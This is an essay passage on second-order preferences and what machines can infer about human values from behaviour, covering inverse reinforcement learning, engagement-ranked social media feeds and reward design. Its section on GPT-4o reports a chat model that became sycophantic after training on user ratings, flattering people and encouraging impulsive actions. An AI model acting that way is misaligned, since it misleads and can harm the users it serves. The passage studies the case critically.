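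The control would be weaker too. Hardly anyone thinks their choices ought to be intransitive, but some dictators told Dana and colleagues that one ought to keep all the money. If people accepted both "share equally" and "keep everything", researchers couldn't tell whether they were agreeing with whatever they read or torn between two real standards. Letting a rule divide the money may also change how responsible someone feels for the result, which mattered a great deal to Norma. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest applying their method to rules of social choice. A version for moral rules would probably have to vary the cost of following the rule and keep the decisions private.

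### Learning without a higher standard

Someone who believes in a flat structure could reply that participants had one consistent ordering all along and made errors at first. This reply is compatible with Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition of a mistake as a violation that the person would not have made had they known about it.

People become more consistent even without hearing about any rule. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, studied the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option to a menu makes a similar but better one more popular. Participants often made a quick choice in line with the effect and then revised it. When they had enough time and incentives, and the main options were not equally good, the effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. *Revealing preference discovery*, by Ferreira and Gravel, models people who choose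 inconsistently in unfamiliar tasks until they learn through practice what they prefer, but describes the evidence for this as mixed.

Nielsen and Rehbeck can't fully exclude this explanation, because they let people revise only the choices that broke a rule. Participants might have changed many of their other choices too, given the chance. One participant reported that the choices that broke a rule had been the hardest to make, and changed all of them to fit. That person may have already meant their choices to follow the rules, and used the rules to find mistakes.

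A clearer sign of two orderings would be someone still feeling drawn to a choice after deciding against it. The statistician Leonard Savage described such a case in 1954. He had broken one of his own axioms when choosing between gambles. On reflection, he reversed a choice and considered the original an error, but he still felt drawn to it. Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded what participants changed, but those changes do not show whether participants still felt drawn to their original choices.

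### New information

Between their first choices and the revisions, participants learned only that their choices conflicted with a rule. They already knew all the prizes and probabilities when they first chose, so new facts about the lotteries cannot explain the revisions.

This reply is stronger against the example of the employer. She may have stopped considering race because she learned that it does not predict how well people work. In that case, she has always had one ordering, with the most productive candidate first, and only her beliefs have changed. Evidence that race did predict productivity would lead her to consider it again, but would not sway someone who had stopped on principle.

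Anna and Ben suggest another test. People who update their beliefs correctly reach the same conclusion from the same facts, whatever order they learn them in. A lasting effect of the order would therefore count against a pure change of belief. It would not prove that there is a metapreference, because people who give too much weight to first impressions would show the same effect.

### Pressure to be consistent

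Participants may also have revised their choices because they were embarrassed to look inconsistent. They made some change in 63% of conflicts with genuine rules and 67% of conflicts with opposite rules, so any pressure to be consistent seems to have been about equally strong in both cases. Such pressure does not explain why they usually kept the genuine rules and dropped the opposites.

But people can endorse an option because they think they already chose it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants often failed to notice and endorsed the face they had rejected. Likewise, someone who thinks they selected the rule on the screen may defend it for that reason.

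The results are also weaker outside the original laboratory. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule just as often. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If the revisions came from careful reflection, one might have expected the higher scorers to be the ones who favored changing their choices.

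Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data, allowing for several observations from each participant. They found that people revised their choices significantly more often for the genuine rule than for its opposite in only two cases, the menu rule and transitivity. They then repeated the test of the menu rule online with 451 people. On average, participants who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The laboratory figures were 71% and 17%. The difference remained online, but 51% of the online participants had accepted the opposite rule, much as many gym members accepted contracts to exercise less.

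In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the absurd opposites had made the genuine rules look more attractive. They left the opposites out, called the rules "choice assistants" and let participants revise all the relevant choices, including those that already fitted the rules. They also presented the lotteries so that people could see a reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. In their main sample of 237 people, acceptance of the four rules they tested averaged 61%.

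Each participant faced four rules, giving 948 participant-rule pairs. In 240 of these, the participant broke the rule and then clearly resolved the violation. In 73 cases (30%), they corrected their choices and endorsed the rule, and in the other 167 (70%), they kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it. Herweg and colleagues conclude that most clear violations are intentional. When they counted only people who had accepted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule.

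They regard that restriction as a source of bias. It does bias an estimate of how many people find the rules compelling, but it makes more sense for testing whether a standard governs the choices of those who hold it. Most of the 167 intentional violations came from people who had not accepted the rule, so their choices did not conflict with a standard they held. In 71 of the 73 corrected cases, the person had accepted the rule before seeing the conflict and then changed their choices to fit it, as Hirschman's test requires.

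It is less clear how far these standards govern choices when nobody points out a conflict. In the two later studies, as in the first, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. Bayle and colleagues found rates of 18% among those who had accepted the rule and 19% among those who had not, and Herweg and colleagues found 41% and 39%. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions lasted about an hour, so their results cannot show whether participants who corrected their choices would avoid the same violation a month later.

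## What a machine can infer from behaviour alone

Nielsen and Rehbeck could ask people which rules they accepted and then show them where their choices broke those rules. A value learner, a machine that infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or ratings, often has only a record of what they did. The best-known way to use such a record grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. This is easy in chess, where a win can be 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but it is much less clear which numbers would get a robot to clean a table properly.

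In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which takes someone's behaviour and finds a reward function that the behaviour serves. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists had independently arrived at much the same mathematics. One advantage over simply imitating people is that a reward function also indicates what to do in situations that nobody has demonstrated. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

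Many reward functions fit the same behaviour even if people choose perfectly. A function that gives every action a reward of 0 fits any behaviour, because no action is a mistake. A less trivial example is to add 5 to the reward for entering a café and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving. The two changes cancel out for anyone who goes in and comes out again, so they give no reason to change route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour determines a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind. They do little harm while the environment stays the same, because the same actions remain best. The ambiguity is much worse if people may also choose badly.

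### A reward and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by two hidden parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. The machine observes only the resulting policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. It has to recover R from p(R) = π without knowing p.

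Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the machine, in which it already knows the person's whole policy, π, and would learn nothing more by watching for longer. Even then, the policy does not rule out any reward function, because every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

Take someone who smokes whenever they have a cigarette. At least five pairs fit:

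| What the person wants | How they turn wants into action |
|---|---|
| To smoke | Pick the best option |
| To stop | Give in when a cigarette is at hand |
| To stop | Always pick the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Smoke from habit, whatever they want |
| To do exactly what they in fact do | Pick the best option |

Whether a smoker wants to smoke or to stop matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a machine can fetch cigarettes, hide them or do nothing. Fetching them is worth 1 to a person who wants to smoke and −1 to one who wants to stop, hiding them is worth the reverse, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that when several reward functions fit the behaviour, the machine should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. Here that means doing nothing, which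 is worth 1 less than the best action for either person.

That shortfall of 1 is half of the largest possible, 2, and the machine cannot guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the policy.

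### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't identify the right one.

If a pair fits, running its planner on its reward function gives the policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Another short instruction, either "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else", turns the policy into one of the last two pairs in the table. Those two pairs are therefore never much longer than the policy, which makes them at most slightly longer than the right pair, whatever it is.

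Picking the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour may not reveal what they want. A true account of their wants could summarise their behaviour efficiently, but a false account can use the same summary. For example, a program can work out what a person who wants to stop but gives in to temptation would do in each situation, then label the result a habit, which adds very little to the program's length.

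Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Someone who wants to smoke and picks the best option by that standard behaves the same as someone who wants to stop and picks the worst option by that standard, and the program for the second explanation needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture, that the pair most of us would find reasonable is longer than the silly ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and the policy alone does not supply this information, since people disagree about what counts as a bias. The earlier steps of the argument also depend on a programming language in which the extra instructions are short, as they would be in most ordinary languages. Even without the conjecture, the reasonable pair is at best negligibly shorter than the silly ones.

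### A poker player who may want to lose

The idea that a smoker always picks the worst option is hard to believe, so Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the opposite reward function is believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it. Bob is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold and let Bob have it. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win.

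| | Goes by the odds: Bob's hand is probably worse | Goes by Bob's manner: his hand is probably better |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. Either she wants the money and believes from the odds that she has the better hand, or she wants Bob to win and believes from his manner that he has the better hand. Calling is sensible in both cases, but the two reward functions are exact opposites.

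An observer could learn more by watching a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice for a human player, but only because observers already assume a great deal about how people think. They also consider examining the procedure Alice uses to decide. If she calculates a probability from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. This helps only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents the probability of winning, which is hard to establish in a brain.

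*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem with choosing between two physical theories that make identical predictions. The choice of theory makes no practical difference, but the choice between accounts of Alice's preferences does, because a machine that correctly predicts her play under either account would still have to decide whether to help her win.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs assumptions that observation can't supply in order to learn what people value. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. Armstrong's proposal to treat regret as accurate is one example. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

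### Where a second layer would hide

A metaranking gives the machine more to infer, because it has to find several orderings, the person's ranking of them, and whatever determines which ordering governs on a given occasion. An observer who assumes that consistent choices reflect preferences can learn the ordering the person is acting on, but if the planner is unknown, even that ordering is in doubt. The planner-reward model also gives each person a single set of wants, so it cannot represent a smoker's view about which of two orderings should govern.

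An endorsed ordering can leave some trace in behaviour if the person occasionally acts on it. Suppose a contented smoker turns down 5% of the cigarettes they are offered, for no particular reason, and a reluctant smoker, whose wish to stop sometimes prevails, turns down 6%. A machine would need to see about 3,000 offers on average to favour the correct description by odds of 20 to 1. If the reluctant smoker turned down 25%, it would need about 13. Both figures assume the machine knows that a contented smoker turns down exactly 5%. If that rate might be 6%, a contented smoker would fit the reluctant smoker's record just as well, and seeing more offers would not help. The commitments people most often fail to live up to are therefore the hardest to detect from their behaviour.

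Behaviour alone can also leave the reasons behind a preference unclear. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Inverse reinforcement learning can register that she values being vaccinated, but it can't represent that she values this as a way to avoid flu, so the machine can't infer that she values being free of flu. Likewise, a smoker who wants to save money and one who wants to be a better example to their children may both refuse the same cigarettes.

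Recent work that does give people several layers of preference assumes those layers. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They count preferences about which motives should govern among the commitments tied to identity. They draw on psychology and sociology for this layering and call it an axiom.

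Finding a person's metaranking would not settle how much weight to give it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes enormously and only mildly wishes they didn't may not want a machine to hide the packet.

### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

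Researchers have made progress by assuming that people go wrong in a specific way. They usually assume hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value, or a similar fraction. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefit a step later is 30. Before joining, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

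Their behaviour depends on how they handle this reversal. A resolute person joins and exercises anyway. A naive person joins but then goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees going home, so never joins.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for ignorance and inconsistency. They had in mind cases such as a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, where a model may predict behaviour well but miss what the person values. Given a person's choices, the program calculates the probability of many different combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error.

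In one test, a simulated person walks through a small town to find lunch on three occasions. They eat at a doughnut shop twice. On the other occasion, they reach a vegetarian café by a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A program that allows only for random error infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The program that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because temptation explains the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

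This result depends on Evans and colleagues' decision in advance to treat the undiscounted values as the real ones, since "prefers the café" means that the café has the higher total value before any discounting. They had no true answer to check against, and used human judgement as the standard. That standard was not very firm, since the margin of error around 54% includes an even split. People in another group, who saw a single walk without knowing the person's habits or beliefs, more often explained it by ignorance or plain preference than by temptation.

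The detour also shows that a bias can be informative. A person immune to temptation would take the short route to the café and reveal nothing about how they feel about doughnuts. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this more generally with simulated people, because nobody can check a machine's inferences against a real person's reward function. They altered the standard equation for good planning to represent short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control and other biases. In small random environments, for all but one of the biases, there was at least one setting where a machine with a correct model of the bias could infer more than it could from a perfectly rational person.

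A driving simulation had four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way under all four, so the machine learned almost nothing about which was the true one. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. The machine's probability for the true function then typically rose from 25% to about 50%.

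But the machine had to know about the short-sightedness. When Chan and colleagues had it treat biased people as rational apart from random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Knowing the type of bias and its approximate strength was often enough. That is encouraging for engineers, but the type of bias is part of the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't infer the planner from behaviour alone.

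Knowing the bias exactly may not be enough either. Suppose the sophisticated person from the gym example has a neighbour for whom joining also costs 1, but exercising costs only 2 and brings a benefit of 2.

| | First person | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Value of exercising, once they have joined | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −2 + 2/2 = −1 |
| Value of joining, if they foresee going home | −1 | −1 |
| Value of joining and exercising, without discounting | −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 | −1 − 2 + 2 = −1 |

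The first person and the neighbour both stay at home. Even if they sometimes make the worse choice, and do so less often when the loss from it is larger, they err equally often because the loss is the same for both. Yet a machine meant to help them by the undiscounted standard should get the first person to the gym and leave the neighbour alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. Even with unlimited data and knowledge of how someone discounts, a machine in nearly any environment with a limited number of steps will find reward functions that fit equally well but under which different behaviour would be best for a person who discounts exponentially. The exception is when the two kinds of discounting agree about the first step. Exponential discounting, in which value shrinks by the same proportion at every step, is the only kind that never reverses plans. Other environments can narrow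 the range. If the first person would give up 10 to have the benefit immediately and without the exercise, the machine can rule out a benefit of 2.

People may also choose badly because they are still learning how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a machine that watches someone improve with practice. They show that the machine can learn the person's reward function under some assumptions about how the person learns, but that no such guarantee is possible under others. They assume the person's reward function stays fixed, so their results don't cover someone who changes their mind about what to pursue.

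### Statements, corrections and precommitment as data

A natural response is to give the machine more than behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how many kinds of evidence can enter the same calculation. It treats each one as a choice from a set of options and links each option to an outcome the machine can evaluate. If someone switches a robot off instead of leaving it on to finish what it was doing, the machine infers that the person prefers the robot to stand still. Pushing a robot's arm aside works similarly, except that the alternatives are all the other ways the person could have pushed it.

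In their model, the probability that someone with reward function R picks option c is proportional to

exp(β · R(ψ(c))),

where ψ(c) is the outcome linked to the option and β is how reliably the person picks better options. Suppose a smoker tells the machine to hide the cigarettes, when they could have told it to fetch them. If the better outcome is worth 2 more than the other and β is 1, a person who wants to stop says "hide" 88% of the time and one who wants to smoke says it 12% of the time. A machine that started at 50% would now put the probability that the smoker wants to stop at 88%. If β is 0, because people say such things to be polite, the probability stays at 50%.

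Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that each is independent of the others given the reward function. This can hide a second layer of preference. Suppose that lighting a cigarette is as strong a sign of wanting to smoke as the request was of wanting to stop. One cigarette then cancels out the request, and after ten the odds are about 66 million to one that the person wants to smoke. But if one craving caused all ten, they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to ten, and multiplying their probabilities makes a persistent weakness look like a very firm preference.

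Precommitment fits the scheme too. When a smoker throws away a packet at night instead of keeping it, the machine may treat this as choosing a morning without cigarettes over a morning with them. That reading is wrong if the smoker intends to buy another packet on the way to work. If it is right, the machine has learned what the smoker wants at night, but it must still assume that the night-time ordering should decide what the smoker does in the morning. The gym members studied by Carrera and colleagues would be harder to interpret, because many accepted contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less.

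*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers users who deliberately send such signals. Their actions may not reflect their true interests, but a more far-sighted part of them can make an effort, with no direct reward, to steer an algorithm. The effort is informative because it is burdensome. A premise of the model is that the far-sighted part has the users' true interests.

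Each kind of evidence therefore needs an assumed link to what the person values, and more data of the same kinds cannot confirm that link. Behaviour can show whether people who say they want to stop smoking go on to smoke less. If they don't, the wish may have been insincere, or sincere but seldom acted on. The machine can ask whether the smoker meant it, but the answer is another statement that needs an assumed link to what the smoker values. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

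The term "second-order preference" sometimes refers to how preferences compare in strength rather than to which preferences people endorse. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses it this way, for example when someone prefers answer A to B more strongly than C to D, and infers that strength from how quickly people choose. Like Sen's questions about which ordering is closer, this measures how strongly people prefer some options to others within an ordering that the method takes as given.

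*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer to the endorsed ordering. It uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about what they value and how an AI system should act. The premise is that people form preferences about new situations by reflecting, rather than already having them. If so, the dialogue partly creates the preferences it measures, and a different dialogue might lead the same person to endorse something else.

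Using such a dialogue also assumes that preferences formed on reflection should take priority. Franklin and colleagues observe that the conditions theorists impose on idealised preferences, such as full information and enough time to think, are preferences about how to form preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they could reasonably object to a machine that only uses what they say when they are calm.

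## Feeds and chat assistants trained on clicks, ratings and stated wishes

Social media companies have enormous records of what people do but much less information about what they would rather do. Their recommender systems, which choose and order posts or videos for each user, mostly rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet. Ranking by engagement works well for users who endorse the preference ordering they act on. Other users may keep being shown things they wish they could stop watching, even by a company that wants to please them.

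### Longer visits, worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a company that wants its users to be happy but observes only how long they stay. They compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps, although the guest who emptied it may be hoping someone will move the bowl away.

Each user in the model has an impulsive part and a reflective part. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit at all, and it correctly foresees what the impulsive part will do.

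Four numbers determine what happens. An item is worth v on average to the reflective part while it is still interested, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the reflective part wants to continue with probability q, and the item hooks the impulsive part with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. The reflective part therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to the reflective part and take up time worth W each. The average visit lasts

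1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

and its net value to the reflective part is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If that value is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W is 1 and the company starts with content that has v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0. It then tries four changes.

| Content | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.75) | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.875) | 8 | 8 |
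| Padded out (q = 0.9, v = 1.3) | 10 | 3 |
| Extremely moreish (p = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

The first two changes both lengthen visits from five items to eight, but one lowers the value of a visit by 3 and the other raises it by 3. A company that measures only time cannot tell them apart. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, visits get longer until they last ten items and are worth nothing, and beyond that point the user abruptly quits.

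More moreish content can also be better. If v = 2 + p, the best p for the user is about 0.55, where a visit is worth 6.5. A company that maximised time would raise p to about 0.9, where visits last 14 or 15 items and are again worth nothing.

Padded content is like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Even someone with a single preference ordering and no impulsive part would spend longer on it and get less out of it. A gap between time spent and value received therefore doesn't prove that a person has layered preferences.

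### What the company would have to look at

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several observations that could reveal moreishness. One is to survey people after their visits and see whether satisfaction falls when a change makes visits longer. In the example, it would fall from 5 to 2. Comparing long and short visits after the change would be misleading, because a visit of one item would be worth 1 on average and a visit of 20 items about 5. Long visits have higher average value here because the user is more likely to have stayed interested during them.

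The company could also ask people how long they want to stay. If they want five items and consume eight, the excess of three implies that p is 0.75. The number of visitors is informative too, since people differ in what else they could do with their time. With the original content, people visit if W is below 2. With the more moreish content, they visit only if W is below 1.25, so fewer people would visit, but they would stay longer. The content that stays interesting for longer would not drive anyone away.

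Finally, the company could suggest a break, which gives the user's reflective part a chance to end the visit. With the more moreish content, users consume three of the eight items after they have had enough, so many would leave at a break. If more users choose to add break reminders as visits get longer, that also suggests a problem, much as phone limits did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

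These observations still need interpreting. Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the reflective part's preferences are the user's actual preferences, which in effect supplies the metaranking. The number of visitors is a useful signal only if users foresee how long they will stay. A naive user who expects to leave after five items will keep visiting however moreish the content becomes. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that designers cannot draw conclusions about breaks and similar features from the data alone, because the conclusions depend on how the designers understand those features to work. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies here, as it does to any record of behaviour.

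### Twitter's feed and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether a real engagement-based feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed reflects whom people chose to follow, so comparing the two feeds shows what the algorithm adds.

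Participants then saw the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter, and answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection was angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets), more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. It also left people feeling worse about that side. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

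This is good evidence that engagement and stated wishes can diverge, at least on politics, but weaker evidence that one person has two preference orderings. The audit compared feeds and did not record which tweets each participant would have clicked on, so some of the gap may exist because the algorithm predicts individuals poorly. An angry tweet can also hold someone's attention, as a car alarm does, without their wanting it in any sense.

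Milli and colleagues next re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by their answers and kept the top ten. Compared with the algorithm's feed, these tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile between political groups. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

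Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people hearing less from their opponents. Milli and colleagues point out that their pool of 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. They also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. The researchers chose that criterion themselves, since the users' answers had left those tweets tied.

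The side effect suggests that two rankings may be too few. A user may click on an insulting tweet from an opponent, say she doesn't want to see tweets like it, and also believe she ought to hear what opponents think. Her answer is more deliberate than her click, but it concerns one tweet, while her belief concerns the whole feed. If she says no to each opposing tweet, ranking by her answers will give her a feed she would reject. Self-reports had a similar weakness in the restaurant survey.

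### Arguing with posts one dislikes

A later study of the same platform, now called X, also examined what users did (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The researchers collected feeds from 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label each post with any of 19 basic values it expressed, such as tradition or caring. They then compared the values in the posts with those the participants said they held.

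The posts from accounts people followed broadly matched their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, however, the values that the algorithm promoted ran slightly against people's own, with a correlation of −0.15. The correlations with different kinds of engagement suggest why:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
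| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the algorithm's correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's algorithm reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, and if reposts counted the same as likes, replies would carry about twice as much weight as all other engagement combined. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply again. They have not tested this causally, and their engagement data come from only 149 people.

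If the explanation is right, the users may have no inner conflict. Someone who replies to a post she finds cruel may be acting on the values she states. She has one preference ordering, in which she would most like not to see cruelty but would rather object to it than ignore it. The algorithm wrongly counts her replies as evidence that she wants more such posts. Likes and reposts fit her stated values, so giving them more weight might help without any model of a divided self.

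### Flattery and the thumbs-up

Chat assistants can go wrong in a similar way when companies train them on users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

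OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Users' ratings can be a useful training signal and still teach a model to flatter if they are weighted too heavily. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.66 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.62, so the model learns to flatter even though the ratings haven't changed.

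Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

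OpenAI's account doesn't establish a conflict between a wish for praise and a considered wish for honesty, because poor measurement could explain the same events in at least three ways. Users may have rated an answer highly without realising it was flattering. They may also have enjoyed each compliment but disliked a week of them. A single preference ordering over whole weeks of conversation allows for that, but a rating of one answer does not capture it. Finally, the people who liked the update in tests may not have been the people who objected after its release. OpenAI describes aggregate results, which cannot show whether anyone did both.

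The expert testers' judgments don't settle the matter either, because they were based partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Users may not share that standard.

Better evidence would come from looking at the same person's preferences at two levels. ChatGPT lets people write standing instructions. Suppose a user writes "don't flatter me", gives a thumbs-up to an answer she recognises as flattery, and still keeps the instruction when someone shows her the conflict. She would look much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If she deletes the instruction, the rating was the better guide. Long-term satisfaction would not distinguish these cases, because a person can stay satisfied for years with an assistant that indulges a wish she would rather not have.

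### Whether people come back

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate impulsive from reflective preferences using the timing of return visits, without asking users what they prefer. They assume that useful content gives people a lasting reason to come back, while merely gripping content draws them back only briefly.

In their model, every visit temporarily raises the rate of later visits in two ways, one impulsive and one reflective. For a visit s days ago, the increase is

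a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s),

where a₁ and a₂ are the expected numbers of extra visits that each effect directly triggers, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the effects fade. The key assumption is that b₁ is larger than b₂.

Suppose an evening of celebrity gossip and an evening of good science videos each trigger 0.4 extra visits on average. The gossip works only through the impulsive effect, which fades at a rate of 2 a day, and the science videos only through the reflective effect, which fades at 0.1 a day. About 86% of the extra visits from the gossip then come within a day, compared with about 10% of those from the science videos. After a week, the effect of the gossip has vanished, but half of the extra visits from the science videos are still to come. The timing of the visits therefore distinguishes the two evenings, even though the total number does not.

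Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, enough data of this kind identify both effects. On synthetic data, recommending items by estimated reflective preference gave simulated users much more value than maximising engagement did.

The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow one "utility" requires a further assumption. That assumption is most likely to fail for long-term addiction, which Agarwal and colleagues leave out. A reluctant smoker, for example, can keep returning to cigarettes for decades. Allcott and colleagues found that phone use also forms habits that last for weeks, so a slow effect could partly reflect a habit the user dislikes. Conversely, someone who finds the medical advice she needs may have no reason to return.

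### Clicks and ratings together

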